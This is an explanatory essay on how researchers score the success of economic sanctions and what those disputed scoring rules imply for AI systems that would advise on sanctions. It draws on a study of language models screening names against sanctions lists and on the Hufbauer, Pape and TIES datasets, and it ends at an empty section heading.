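# What research on sanctions effectiveness implies for AI systems that advise on economic coercion

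## Economic sanctions and the AI tools used around them

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or travel that governments place on another state, or on particular firms and people, to change what they do. The sender is the state or body that threatens or imposes a sanction, and the target is the state, firm or person under pressure. A concession is a change in the target's policy towards what the sender demanded. Researchers treat each dispute in which a sender threatens or imposes sanctions as one sanctions episode. For decades they have collected episodes into datasets to find out how often concessions follow, and they still disagree.

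The disagreement matters for AI advisers, meaning systems that rank, draft or recommend coercive economic measures for a human decision-maker. These systems need a standard for judging sanctions, and the disputed research is the obvious source.

### The main instruments

An asset freeze stops a person or firm from using property under the sender's jurisdiction. The main US list of asset-freeze targets is the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List, or SDN List, which the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) maintains. Americans must block any property of a listed party that comes into their possession, and generally may not do business with that party. These rules also apply to US citizens abroad and to the foreign branches of US companies.

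Trade bans stop some or all imports and exports, while financial bans cut off loans, payments or investment. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) uses the Global Sanctions Database, which holds 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Complete trade embargoes covered 3% of all country pairs in the early 1990s but have covered less than 0.1% since 2003. In about four-fifths of the sanctioned pairs in 2023, the sender used only other measures, such as financial restrictions, travel bans and arms embargoes.

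Export controls deny a target particular goods and technologies. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign parties that need special permission to receive controlled items. *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2025), an annual count by the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that the department's "foreign direct product rules" also cover goods that foreign factories make with US machinery or software.

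Secondary sanctions put pressure on outsiders who deal with the target. Since June 2024, for example, foreign banks have risked sanctions if they handle a transaction for any party on the SDN List under the main US order on Russia. As of March 2025, OFAC had not used that power against a bank. Of the 612 persons whom the Trump administration listed under Iran-related authorities in 2025, 470 were not Iranian, according to CNAS's *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2026).

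### Who decides, and the stages of an episode

In the US, the president usually opens a sanctions programme by executive order, and Congress can create or repeal sanctions by statute. OFAC administers more than 30 programmes, each with its own legal test for who may be listed. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Impact Assessment* (2026) for OFAC's computer systems, a group within OFAC identifies targets, researches the grounds for listing them and assembles the evidence into a package for legal review. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls. In the EU, member states must agree unanimously in the Council to impose sanctions. The EU's foreign policy chief and the European Commission prepare the measures, and national authorities enforce them.

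A sanctions episode may begin with a threat stage, when the sender has only announced that it might impose a sanction. The imposition stage starts when the sanction takes effect. The sender can then tighten, suspend, renew or lift it, and episodes often return to an earlier stage. On September 29, 2025, the US Commerce Department announced a rule extending Entity List restrictions to any firm at least half owned by a listed party. China responded with export controls on rare earth elements. In October the two governments agreed to suspend both measures, and on November 10 the Commerce Department delayed its rule for a year. By contrast, Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, reports that the US re-imposed several measures on Iran in July 2026, after the breakdown of a June memorandum that had paused the fighting and set up nuclear talks.

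EU sanctions lapse unless the member states renew them. The EU's human rights regime, for example, was extended to December 2026, as the legal charity REDRESS noted in *Sanctions at a Crossroads as U.S. Misuse Continues*. Many sanctions end quickly, but some last for decades. Felbermayr and colleagues find that 5.4% of those that began in the 1950s are still in place.

A sanction can also end without the target having conceded anything. The US ended most of its Syria programme in June 2025, after rebels had overthrown the Assad government, but kept Assad and others from the old regime on the list under a different authority. In July 2026 OFAC removed 84 names from the SDN List, including those of dead people and defunct companies, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). The removals were part of a clean-up that has removed or updated over 1,100 listings, according to U.S. Treasury's *Treasury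 Announces Fourth Round of Sanctions Modernization Actions*.

### Growth in use

Felbermayr and colleagues count about 600 active sanctions programmes in 2023, up from about 200 in 2013. About 12% of all country pairs had a sanction between them. The US accounts for almost half of all cases in most years and the EU for about a tenth.

Between 2020 and 2023, sanctions of some kind affected an average of 26.8% of world trade in goods, the highest share on record, though they did not stop all of that trade. Trade sanctions alone affected 12.1%, and even those rarely cover everything that two countries sell each other.

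New US listings have fallen since their peak. By CNAS's count, OFAC added 3,135 people and organisations to the SDN List in 2024 and 1,764 in 2025, while additions to the Entity List fell from 523 to 183. But Gibson Dunn's *International Trade 2025 Year-End Update* notes that the total number of parties under US sanctions kept rising. Other senders also kept adding names, with growth in 2025 of 17% for Canada, 13% for Switzerland and 11% for the EU, according to *2025 Sanctions Year in Review* from the compliance-data vendor Castellum.AI.

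### Screening names and transactions

Longer sanctions lists mean more work for those who must apply them, which is one reason for the interest in automation. AI could screen names and transactions against the lists, look for evasion, measure how much economic pressure a sanction exerts, or recommend which sanctions to use. These four jobs are quite different, and they appear here roughly in order from most to least publicly documented.

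Sanctions screening is a name search, and most of its alerts are false. OFAC's public search tool compares spellings and sounds, and lets users set how close a match must be. Banks run similar software over all their customers and pay analysts to clear the false alarms. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tested whether open-weight language models, which a bank can run on its own machines, could take over the analysts' task.

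Huyut took 7,103 entries for individuals from the UK and EU sanctions lists and invented 12,200 bank customers. Of these, 1,200 were listed people with variations in the spelling of their names or in their birth dates. The other 11,000 were innocent, though some shared a name or birth date with someone on the lists. Conventional matching software raised alerts, and three models judged each one under a written policy. The policy allowed them to clear a customer only on clear evidence that the customer was not the listed person, and everyone else went to a human investigator. Huyut compared the models with a simple rule that cleared customers whose birth dates conflicted with the lists and sent the rest to an investigator.

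The models saved investigators a lot of work. Of 1,653 innocent customers with alerts, the rule sent 298 to an investigator, while the three models sent 206, 86 and 7. The models also wrongly cleared between 1.5% and 2.2% of the listed persons who had triggered an alert. All three met the safety standard Huyut had set in advance, which allowed a model's miss rate to be at most two percentage points higher than the rule's.

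Then Huyut noticed that the rule had missed people too, which should have been impossible. The program that generated small errors in birth dates had mistakenly given 21 listed people dates that really did conflict with the list. With those 21 removed, the rule missed nobody, the models missed 1.6% to 2.2%, and no model could be shown to meet the standard. In 17 of its 24 misses, one model judged both the name and the date compatible with the list entry but cleared the customer anyway. An investigator who read only the reasoning would have found nothing wrong. Huyut concludes that a fixed rule should handle the dates and that human reviewers should sample the alerts a model clears, because the dangerous errors are among those.

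The customers were synthetic and the models were of moderate size, so larger models may do better. The matching software was a bigger weakness than the models. It found only 69% of listed persons with Arabic-origin names in Turkish spelling, and even a better model could not have caught the rest because it would not have received alerts for them.

### Finding evasion and measuring pressure

Evidence on the use of AI to detect sanctions evasion comes mostly from statements of intent. Malik (2025), the Treasury's chief AI officer, writes in *U.S. Department of the Treasury's AI Strategy for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* that AI models help to find suspicious patterns in financial transactions, including signs of sanctions evasion. Malik lists current and planned uses together, so it is hard to tell which are already in use. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, reports that the Treasury office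 that oversees OFAC is expanding its use of such tools, but AWS sells to governments and has an interest in reporting this. Neither source gives error rates like those Huyut measured.

There is even less on measuring economic pressure with AI. Malik mentions machine learning for forecasting economic trends and assessing macroeconomic risk, but doesn't connect either to sanctions. Economists estimate what sanctions cost a target, mainly with statistical models of trade, and an AI system could presumably help them.

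But a good estimate of the cost would not be enough to predict whether the target will give way. Felbermayr and colleagues recall that when Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, economists tended to expect the severe cost of sanctions to make Saddam Hussein withdraw within a year, while many political scientists doubted it. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, almost all scholars agreed that sanctions would do serious economic damage and that Russia would stay in Ukraine regardless.

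### Recommending sanctions

As of early December 2026, no public record shows a government letting an AI system choose sanctions, but a system from the University of Southern California searches for ways to apply economic pressure.

The closest thing to direct evidence is the privacy assessment of OFAC's systems, dated March 25, 2026. Its form offers five descriptions of AI-related systems, the first covering any that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, and OFAC ticked "None of the above". The assessment covers the software that supports a listing from the evidence package through legal review to publication, which is probably where an automated system for picking targets would be found.

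It does not cover every tool officials use. Treasury has been piloting a secure AI chat service whose users include policy staff, according to Malik, and in February it carried out a separate privacy assessment of ChatGPT Enterprise (U.S. Treasury, 2026). An official could ask a chatbot for sanctions options against a country, paste the answer into a memo and send it to a superior. This use of AI advice would leave hardly any public trace.

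The official inventories would probably miss AI used in sanctions work. Treasury's public list of AI uses grew from 54 entries in 2024 to 129 in the latest edition, according to FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*. The tax service has 61 of them and a bank regulator has 26, and FedScoop mentions none for sanctions. That absence proves little under the White House budget office's instructions for these inventories, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). Agencies leave out AI in national security systems and in the intelligence community, and the Defense Department does not file at all. Agencies that do file may withhold entries from the public version on legal grounds, though not to avoid embarrassment. They may also report common uses collectively, including first drafts of briefings and summaries of long reports. In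 its commentary *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group, asks Treasury to explain how it decides what goes into the inventory.

All of these documents are American, and they support a fairly narrow conclusion. OFAC says its listing software contains no AI, and it is unknown how much its staff rely on general-purpose chatbots.

### What an adviser would need

US law defines AI as a machine-based system that works towards "a given set of human-defined objectives". An objective is the quantity that people build, train or instruct a system to make as large as possible. Without one, an AI adviser cannot rank an asset freeze above an export ban. Often the thing people care about is difficult to measure, so designers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes its place.

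Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises it. For example, a bus company's managers may want passengers to arrive on time, but only have figures for the share of buses that reach the last stop on schedule. That share is a decent guide as long as nobody is trying to raise it. If the managers tie drivers' pay to it, a driver who is running late can catch up by driving past stops where people are waiting, so the punctuality figures improve while more passengers are left behind.

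The goal of sanctions might be to end a war, and the proxy for success might be a fall in the target's trade. An AI adviser that scored options by lost trade would favour the harshest ones, whether or not they made a concession more likely.

An adviser also needs past cases to learn which outcomes tend to follow which measures. The Global Sanctions Database has 1,547 cases, but they are spread across nine stated objectives, five types of sanction and more than seventy years, which leaves few of any one kind. Felbermayr and colleagues caution that the stated objectives may not be the real ones. The database also leaves out unofficial boycotts, which China has often used against its trading partners, so a system that learned only from these cases would have little information about such boycotts.

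Someone also has to test the advice. Huyut could mark the models' answers because Huyut had invented the customers and knew which of them were on the list. Even then, the mistake in the data came to light only when a simple rule gave an unexpected result. A recommendation to sanction a country can't be marked this way because, whether or not the government follows it, nobody can observe what the target would have done under the other choice.

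## How researchers score a sanction as a success

Most systems for scoring past sanctions combine two judgements: how much of its demand the sender got, and how much the sanctions contributed to that result. Published success rates range from 4% to 56%, and much of that spread comes from differences in the scoring rules.

### Two scores, multiplied

The best-known scoring system comes from a team at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, which began collecting episodes in 1982. The third edition of the team's study, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), covers 174 episodes from 1914 to 2000. Some episodes had several targets, goals or phases, so the team counted 204 observations and gave each one two scores from 1 to 4.

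| Score | Policy result | Contribution of the sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failed | Negative |
| 2 | Unclear but possibly positive | Little or none |
| 3 | Sender's goals partly realised | Substantial |
| 4 | Sender's goals largely or entirely realised | Decisive |

The team multiplies the two scores and calls a product of 9 or more a success. The only products that reach 9 are 3 × 3, 3 × 4 and 4 × 4, so a case is a success exactly when both scores are at least 3. If the sender got everything it wanted but the sanctions contributed little, the case scores 4 × 2 = 8 and counts as a failure.

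By this rule, 70 of the 204 observations (34%) were successes. The success rate was 51% for modest demands, such as the release of a political prisoner, and 31% for attempts at regime change. If we ignore the contribution score and count every case with a policy result of 3 or 4, the overall rate rises to 54%. So in roughly 40 cases the sender got at least part of what it wanted, but the team gave the sanctions little or no credit.

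Hufbauer and colleagues took their scores largely from the conclusions of scholars who had studied single episodes. They acknowledge that this involves a good deal of judgement, because senders have several goals at once, change them along the way, and use other kinds of pressure too. They think relying on other people's assessments reduces their own bias, but say the method works better when two or more scholars have examined a case. The wording of the scale also varies, with a contribution score of 3 described as "substantial" in one chapter and "modest" in a later one. A coder who had "modest" in mind would presumably give more 3s.

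A one-point change in a score can turn a success into a failure. The team gives the sanctions against apartheid South Africa, one of the most famous successes on record, a 4 for result and a 3 for contribution. The product is 12, which makes the case a clear success. But *Sanctions on South Africa*, a paper on the measures of the mid-1980s, argues that their role was probably very small, because their economic impact was limited and the political change came long afterwards. If that is right, the contribution score should be 2 and the product 8, which would make the case a failure.

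### Pape's recount

The sharpest attack on these scores came from the political scientist Robert Pape, who worked from the second edition of the study, published in 1990. It had 115 cases, and its authors claimed success in 40. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, accepted a success only if it passed three tests:

- The target conceded a significant part of what the sender demanded.
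- The sender threatened or imposed the sanctions before the target changed its behaviour.
- No other explanation for the change was more credible.

Pape counted five of the 115 cases as successes, or 4%. He also removed 30 entries as double counts, trade disputes, strategic embargoes or wartime economic disruption. Five successes in the remaining 85 cases is a rate of 6%.

Most of the rejected successes failed the last test. Pape attributes 18 cases to force. Six of these ended in military defeat. For example, Indian troops conquered the state of Hyderabad in four days in 1948, so India's economic pressure had little to do with the result. In seven more, the target gave in to a military threat. Rhodesia's white minority government withstood sanctions for ten years and sought terms only after guerrillas had gained bases in Mozambique and more Soviet and Chinese aid. The other five were foreign-backed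 coups, including those in Iran in 1953 and South Vietnam in 1963.

When a sender had used both economic and military pressure, Pape looked at the timing. If the target conceded long after the sanctions began but shortly after a military threat, he attributed the concession to the threat, unless the target's leaders had credibly said otherwise at the time.

In eight more cases, Pape found no meaningful concession that the sanctions could have produced. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 did not change American or Dutch policy towards Israel. India had already decided on the farm policies the US demanded in 1965. In the Tehran hostage crisis, Pape thinks Iran coerced the US, because the US had to freeze the shah's assets and bar American claims against Iran to get the hostages back.

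Pape considered six cases ordinary commercial disputes. Four were about compensation for property that a government had seized, one was about the volume of Soviet-Finnish trade, and one was about the price of Chilean copper. He left three cases undecided. In one, the Netherlands was losing a war in Indonesia in 1949 when the US threatened to cut off its Marshall Plan aid, and either pressure alone would probably have been enough to make the Dutch concede.

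The five cases that Pape still counted as successes are not very impressive. The Soviet Union agreed to release six British nationals accused of spying, Canada agreed to keep its embassy in Tel Aviv, and El Salvador agreed not to free three men who had murdered Americans. South Korea cancelled a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, and Nepal agreed not to buy weapons from China. Pape had doubts about several of these cases, and he credited the South Korean one to sanctions mainly because he lacked firm evidence for any other explanation.

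Kimberly Elliott, one of the original team, replied in *The Sanctions Glass* (Elliott, 1998). Her main complaint was that Pape had judged the study as if it claimed that sanctions caused the outcomes senders wanted, when its purpose was to find out whether and how sanctions contributed to them. Pape defended his original findings in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (Pape, 1998).

Elliott's distinction is valid and resolves much of the disagreement. If sanctions and an army both put pressure on a government, the sanctions may well have contributed even though the army would have won without them. If we concede to Elliott all 18 cases that Pape attributes to force and the three undecided ones, adding Pape's five successes gives a total of 26, or 23% of the 115 cases.

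A looser idea of "contribution" doesn't settle the other 14 cases, which depend on whether the target conceded anything in response to the sanctions and whether a dispute over copper prices belongs in the data. It also doesn't resolve the case of Greece in 1925, one of the 18, where according to Pape the League of Nations had rejected economic sanctions and sent ships instead.

Pape's method had its own bias. He re-examined the 40 claimed successes but did not check whether any of the claimed failures had really succeeded, so his recount could only lower the number of successes.

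### TIES and the Global Sanctions Database

Later datasets mostly record how an episode ended, without judging how much the sanctions contributed. The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) data contain 1,412 episodes, including some that never went beyond a threat, which tends to raise the success rate. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, who built the dataset, published success rates in 2014 using three definitions of success. *Sanctions Effectiveness*, a set of online course notes, reproduces those rates. Because 388 episodes had no recorded final outcome, the researchers calculated each rate twice, once counting those episodes as failures and once leaving them out.

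| What counts as a success | Successes | Share of all 1,412 | Share of the 1,024 with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target gives way, partly or fully | 384 | 27% | 38% |
| The target gives way, or the two sides negotiate a settlement | 576 | 41% | 56% |
| The coder thinks the sender met more of its goals than the target did | 454 | 32% | 44% |

Counting negotiated settlements adds 192 successes. How missing outcomes are treated matters about as much, since that alone moves the middle row from 41% to 56%. The last row uses the coder's impression, on a scale of 1 to 10, of how far each side achieved its goals. It is the only one of the three definitions that considers the target's goals, but it also depends most openly on who does the coding.

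The Global Sanctions Database sorts finished cases into total success, partial success, negotiated settlement and failure. Felbermayr and colleagues, who use its fourth release, say these codes come from public documents and official announcements by the sender. That makes them easier to check than a scholar's opinion about who deserves credit. But governments like to announce that their policies have worked, and one that has tired of a sanction has a reason to say the target has done enough. Felbermayr and colleagues advise caution about declarations that end sanctions after many years, because the sender's aims may have changed.

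The success rate also depends on whether ongoing cases are counted. The database has 455 cases in which the sender cited human rights. About 40% are still in place, about 40% ended in total or partial success, 5% in a settlement and 15% in failure. The success rate is therefore about 40% of all cases but about two-thirds of those that have ended.

Another collection, EUSANCT, covers sanctions by the EU, the UN and the US. Its cases, like those of TIES and the Hufbauer team, are now part of the Global Sanctions Database. Because these collections overlap, a developer who trained an AI model on one and tested it on another would often be testing it on episodes from its training data.

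### One episode, several scores

Haiti is a good case for comparing the scoring systems. In September 1991 the army under General Raoul Cédras overthrew the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide. The US and its neighbours responded with sanctions, and the UN added an oil and arms embargo in June 1993. In July Cédras signed an agreement to let Aristide return, and in August the Security Council suspended the embargo. Cédras did not carry out the agreement, and the Council reimposed the embargo in October. In September 1994, with American troops already on their way to invade, Cédras agreed in talks with former US president Jimmy Carter to give up power. Aristide returned in October and the UN lifted its sanctions.

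Hufbauer and colleagues use Haiti as an example of both a complete success in policy, which scores 4, and a negative contribution from sanctions, which scores 1. Multiplying the two gives 4, which counts as a failure. They give the contribution a 1 because the sanctions drove desperate migrants towards the United States. Yet elsewhere in the book they list Haiti among the cases in which force swamped the effect of the sanctions, and observe that sanctions in such cases were often a necessary prelude to stronger measures. A coder who gave more weight to that observation could defend a contribution score of 3, which would raise Haiti's overall score to 12.

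The Hufbauer score for Haiti is published. We can estimate the other systems' scores by applying their definitions to the same events. Pape's recount stopped at 1990, but his tests would almost certainly count Haiti as a failure, because Cédras gave way three years after the first sanctions, when an invasion was hours away.

Under the TIES definitions, the coder has to decide whether Cédras simply gave way in the Carter talks or negotiated a settlement. Haiti is a success on the first definition only if he gave way, but it is a success on the second in either case. The coder's impression of whose goals were met would probably favour the sender, since Aristide got the presidency back. The Global Sanctions Database relies on the sender's own statements, and Haiti looks like a total success there because the Security Council ended the embargo once the president it wanted was back in office.

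Before scoring a case, researchers also have to decide when it ended. The Hufbauer team treats an episode as over when either side changes its policy "in a significant way". A researcher who thought the July 1993 agreement on Haiti was significant could close the case in August, when the Council suspended the embargo, and record that an oil embargo had worked within weeks and without military force. Another researcher who agreed on every event but closed the case later could record the opposite outcome.

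### What a model would learn from these codes

An AI adviser trained on the sanctions record would take its labels from codes like these. A label is the answer attached to each past case, used to train a model or to check its predictions. When two datasets disagree about an episode, at least one of the labels is wrong for what the developer wants the model to predict.

The Pape dispute gives a rough idea of how much researchers disagree. If Pape would have accepted the Hufbauer team's judgment on all 75 cases it did not count as successes, the two sides agree on those 75 and on Pape's five successes, or 70% of the 115 cases. Someone who marked every case a failure without reading any would have agreed with the Hufbauer team on 65%.

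The same arithmetic would distort any test of an AI adviser. A model that always predicted failure would be right in 65% of cases under the Hufbauer labels and 96% under Pape's. An examiner who used Pape's labels might conclude that the model was an excellent adviser, even though it had learned nothing about sanctions.

The choice of label also affects which advice looks right. In an appendix, Hufbauer and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much each explanatory factor raises or lowers the odds of a good outcome. They ran it three times on the same 184 observations with the same factors, changing only the outcome: first the policy result, then the contribution of the sanctions, then the combined success score.

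When success was measured by the combined score, a modest demand multiplied the odds of success by about four. When it was measured by the policy result alone, the multiple was about 1.3, which could not be distinguished from no effect. Friendly relations before the dispute improved the odds on the combined score but made no clear difference to the policy result. More trade between the target and the sender was associated with better policy results but had no clear effect on the combined score.

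The same 184 observations would therefore lead to different advice, depending on the score used in training. An adviser trained on the combined score would tell officials to ask for little and put pressure on friendly countries, while one trained on the policy result would tell them to look for targets that depend on trade with their country.

Costlier sanctions were more likely to succeed under all three labels. Each additional percentage point of national income that the target lost was associated with a 14% to 20% increase in the odds of success. Pape found no significant relationship between cost and success in the recoded cases, but his test was weak because it had only a handful of successes, and it used an older set of cases and a simpler method. Still, a developer who had seen only the Hufbauer results would have good reason to think the link was reliable.

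The statistical method can matter too. Drury (1998) reanalysed the Hufbauer data in *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"* and argued that problems in the original analysis significantly affected its policy recommendations.

The political scientists Dashti-Gibson, Davis and Radcliff raised a further objection to the combined score in 1997. They argued that the purpose of a statistical study is to find out what sanctions contribute, so it makes no sense to include a scholar's opinion of that contribution in the outcome. A machine learning model trained on the combined score would partly learn what historians tend to believe about sanctions, and anyone who evaluated it with the same score would reward it for repeating those beliefs.

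The Hufbauer team replies that policymakers want to know both whether they can get the outcome and whether sanctions will "do the trick", which is a fair description. But a label based on the policy result alone would teach a model that sanctions on Haiti worked, even though the threat of invasion may have produced that result.

### Whether a consistent label is good enough

A developer might reply that an adviser needs only to rank the options correctly, which it can do even if the scale is too strict with all of them. Suppose one kind of demand succeeds 60% of the time and another 30%, and a strict coder counts only half of the successes of each kind. The recorded rates are then 30% and 15%, and the adviser still picks the better option.

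This is correct if the errors fall evenly across the options, but in the sanctions data they fall unevenly. The table compares modest demands with attempts to bring down a government, using scores from the second edition, Pape's recoding of the same entries, and the third edition.

| Sender's goal | Second edition (1990) | After Pape's recoding | Third edition (2007) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 17 of 51 (33%) | 4 of 51 (8%) | 22 of 43 (51%) |
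| Destabilisation or regime change | 11 of 21 (52%) | 0 of 21 (0%) | 25 of 80 (31%) |

On the original scores, toppling a government was the goal that sanctions were most likely to achieve, but after Pape's recoding no such case counted as a success. Of the 11 successes he removed, Pape attributed nine to force, called one a trade dispute and left one undecided. A sender that wants to remove a government often also supports a coup or a guerrilla army, so a stricter rule about force eliminates most successes of that kind. The rule has much less effect on demands to free a few prisoners.

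The third edition also reverses the original order, even though the same team used essentially the same scale. Much of the reversal probably comes from changes to the categories. The team widened "destabilisation" to include efforts to promote democracy, added the cases of the 1990s and revised some old evaluations. The number of modest demands fell from 51 to 43 while the dataset grew, so some entries must have moved or dropped out. An adviser trained on the 1990 edition would have learned that regime change is more likely to succeed than a modest demand, the opposite of what it would have learned from the 2007 edition.

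Labels that depend on official announcements could also bias a model. If one government declares victory whenever it lifts a sanction, while another lifts its sanctions quietly, a model trained on their statements would wrongly rate the first government's methods as more effective. This would happen even if the coders applied their rule with perfect consistency.

The developer's reply is more convincing for very similar options. If an official is choosing between an asset freeze and a travel ban against the same target for the same purpose, most scoring errors should affect both about equally. But senders often impose such measures together, and researchers can't tell from a single outcome code for the whole case which measure affected the outcome.

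Even a perfectly consistent success label would leave out what the sanction cost the sender. *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice* (Baldwin, 1999) argues that sanctions can be a better choice than force even when they are less likely to work, provided they cost sufficiently less. The Hufbauer team scores the cost to the sender on a separate four-point scale but doesn't use that score to decide what counts as a success. An adviser that ranked options by predicted success would treat a low-cost success and a ruinously costly one as equally good.

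A developer can at least find out how much a system's ranking of options depends on the codebook by training and grading the same system on several sets of labels and comparing the rankings. The advice to prefer modest demands over regime change would hold up on Pape's labels and in the third edition, but not on the original 1990 scores.

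## What a sanction is for, and how to state it as an objective

Most published success scores depend on whether the target gave way, which makes little sense for a sanction that nobody expected to produce a concession. Biersteker and Hudáková point out in *UN sanctions and peace negotiations* (2015) that UN resolutions on al-Qaeda since September 2001 made no specific demands of its leaders. The Security Council mainly wanted to limit what the group could do, and the group's transfers through ordinary banks almost stopped. An AI adviser that learned only from whether targets conceded would classify these sanctions as a failure.

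### The purposes a sanction can serve

*Evaluating the success of international sanctions* (Jones and Portela, 2020) reviews several lists of what sanctions are for. James Barber's 1979 list sorts goals by audience. Primary goals concern the target's behaviour, secondary goals the sender's own public, and tertiary goals the rest of the world. Barber thought a sender could achieve its secondary and tertiary goals even if the target never changed its behaviour. James Lindsay's 1986 list includes deterrence and subversion, which means undermining the target's government. More recent writers, such as Kimberly Elliott and Francesco Giumelli, consider whether sanctions constrain the target or signal disapproval, as well as whether they coerce.

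Between them, these lists give an adviser at least five purposes to tell apart.

| Purpose | What would count as success |
|---|---|
| Force a concession | The target does what the sender demands |
| Constrain the target | The target pays more for what it needs, or has to change its plans |
| Signal a norm | Other countries condemn or isolate the target |
| Deter others | Other governments decide against doing the same thing |
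| Satisfy a domestic audience | Voters or lobby groups at home approve |

One sanction often serves several purposes at once. Hufbauer has written that Western sanctions on South Africa, and on China after the Tiananmen Square massacre, were mainly a response to domestic pressure, a moral statement and a warning to future offenders, and that the effect on the target was "almost secondary". Yet Hufbauer's team scored South Africa as a clear success in changing the target's policy. A model trained on that score would learn about policy change, which Hufbauer considered the least important purpose of those sanctions.

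Some sanctions have purposes outside these five. According to Jones and Portela, members of the European Community sanctioned Argentina during the Falklands War mainly to align themselves with Britain. Britain sanctioned Rhodesia to satisfy African opinion and keep the Soviet Union out, without expecting the white minority government to yield. Other sanctions are closer to punishment. Nossal (1989) borrows a distinction from the sociologist Johan Galtung between acts meant to resolve a conflict and "expressive" acts, which mostly release the tension the conflict has built up.

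### Success rates for each purpose

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium (2019), a group of more than 50 scholars and practitioners, scored sanctions separately on each of three purposes. It split 23 sets of UN sanctions into 63 episodes, starting a new one when the type, target or purpose of the sanctions changed. Its coders first decided which purposes each episode had, mainly from the text of the UN resolution. A demand that the target "desist from" something indicates coercion, while the choice of people and goods to restrict can indicate constraint.

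The coders then give each purpose an outcome score from 1 to 5 and a score from 0 to 5 for how much the sanctions contributed. A contribution score of 3 means that the sanctions "reinforced other measures". The coders call the sanctions effective if the outcome is at least 4 and the contribution at least 3, mixed if the outcome is 3 and the contribution at least 3, and ineffective if either score is below 3. Biersteker and Hudáková report the results.

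| Rating | When the aim was to coerce | When it was to constrain | When it was to signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 10% | 27% | 27% |
| Mixed | 10% | 17% | 30% |
| Ineffective | 80% | 56% | 43% |

The Security Council mainly wanted to coerce in nearly 60% of the episodes, but coercion is what its sanctions achieved least often. The gap between the 10% rate for coercion and the 27% rate for constraint comes partly from the scales, though. A target has to meet most of the Council's objectives to score 4 for coercion, but only has to face higher costs and make minor changes of strategy to score 4 for constraint. The coercion rate is also based on only five effective episodes.

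Biersteker and Hudáková put the average success rate across all three purposes at 22%. They say in a note that this figure is inflated because it weights the purposes equally, even though coercion is harder than signalling. Different weights would give a different success rate from the same scores.

The pattern also depends on the subject of the dispute. In counter-terrorism cases, sanctions were effective at constraining in two-thirds of episodes and at coercing in only 14%. In the seven nuclear proliferation episodes, which involved Iran and North Korea, they were not effective for any purpose.

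### Comparing a sanction with the alternatives

Officials can't decide whether to impose a sanction from a success rate alone, even one that measures success at the right purpose. Baldwin argues that they need to know how effective the sanction will be, for which goals and targets, at what cost, and compared with what else they could do. A sanction with a 10% chance of success may be worth imposing if every alternative is less promising. The Hufbauer team's success rate for sanctions is about one in three, which critics often call low. For comparison, Baldwin cites estimates that governments that start wars succeed between 40% and 72% of the time, and those estimates don't account for what the wars cost.

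Baldwin uses a rule from the economist Herbert Simon for choosing between a cheap option with small results and an expensive one with large results. Under this rule, the fair comparison is between the expensive option and the cheap one plus whatever else the savings could pay for.

Doing nothing needs an accurate description too. When President Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union after its invasion of Afghanistan, the US had already agreed to sell the Soviets 25 million tons of grain in 1980. Some critics said the US should have done nothing, which would have meant going ahead with the largest such deal on record. An AI adviser that scored "no action" as zero would overlook the sale.

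Baldwin breaks success down into five dimensions: effectiveness, the cost to the sender, the cost to the target, and how much each side has at stake. The target's stakes matter because a sender deserves more credit for a difficult result. Unlike businesses, which can add up gains and losses in money, governments have no common unit for combining these dimensions. The sender's costs are especially hard to score because they normally count against a sanction but also make a signal believable. Carter's embargo was more convincing than a diplomatic protest because it cost the US something. If a developer subtracts the sender's costs from the score, the adviser will tend to choose signals that cost too little to be believed.

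Baldwin also rejects the advice to make modest demands, which the Hufbauer team's combined score seems to support. Baldwin defines success as achieving a given set of goals, so changing the goals can't be a way to succeed. Baldwin accepts that most goals are means to something larger and that an official may be wise to reconsider one. But an AI adviser should present a change of goal as a separate suggestion, not quietly swap a hard goal for an easy one when it ranks the options.

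### Whether broad goals make every sanction a success

If sanctions have many purposes, their defenders can almost always find one that was achieved. Pape objected on these grounds when Baldwin counted the costs imposed on a target as part of a sanction's success. Pape considers a sanction a failure if the target suffers but refuses to concede.

Baldwin replies with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which your enemy buys a bullet and you buy a bulletproof vest. The bullet never hurts you, but it was a good investment for your enemy if the vest was expensive and a waste of money if the vest was cheap. This is a fair answer when the sender set out to wear the target down, but a much weaker one when the sender wanted a concession and began to talk about costs only after failing to get it.

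Jones and Portela want researchers to study more goals, but they share some of Pape's worry. They warn that people could use a longer list to defend sanctions that cause suffering without changing the target's policy. Some goals are almost impossible to fail at. A government that wants voters to see it acting achieves this by announcing the sanction. Jones and Portela think signalling is arguably just as automatic, since every sanction sends a signal.

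Signalling can be a meaningful objective if its definition includes an effect the sanction might not have. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's coders judged sanctions ineffective at signalling in 43% of cases, because their criteria included evidence that the target had been isolated or stigmatised.

It also helps to decide, before a sanction starts, what it is for and what evidence it will be judged by. Emily Blanchard, a former chief economist of the State Department, recommends this in Brookings' *A Sanctions Guidebook for Policymakers*. In March 2022 President Biden presented the collapse of the rouble as a result of the sanctions on Russia. The rouble soon rose above its pre-invasion value, helped by strict controls on moving money out of the country. Blanchard thinks claims like Biden's set a misleading standard and made it harder to maintain support for the sanctions. The restrictions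 on missile components were meant to make the war costlier and harder for Russia, so she would judge them by the cost and quality of Russia's weapons.

### The missing targets in the Russia sanctions

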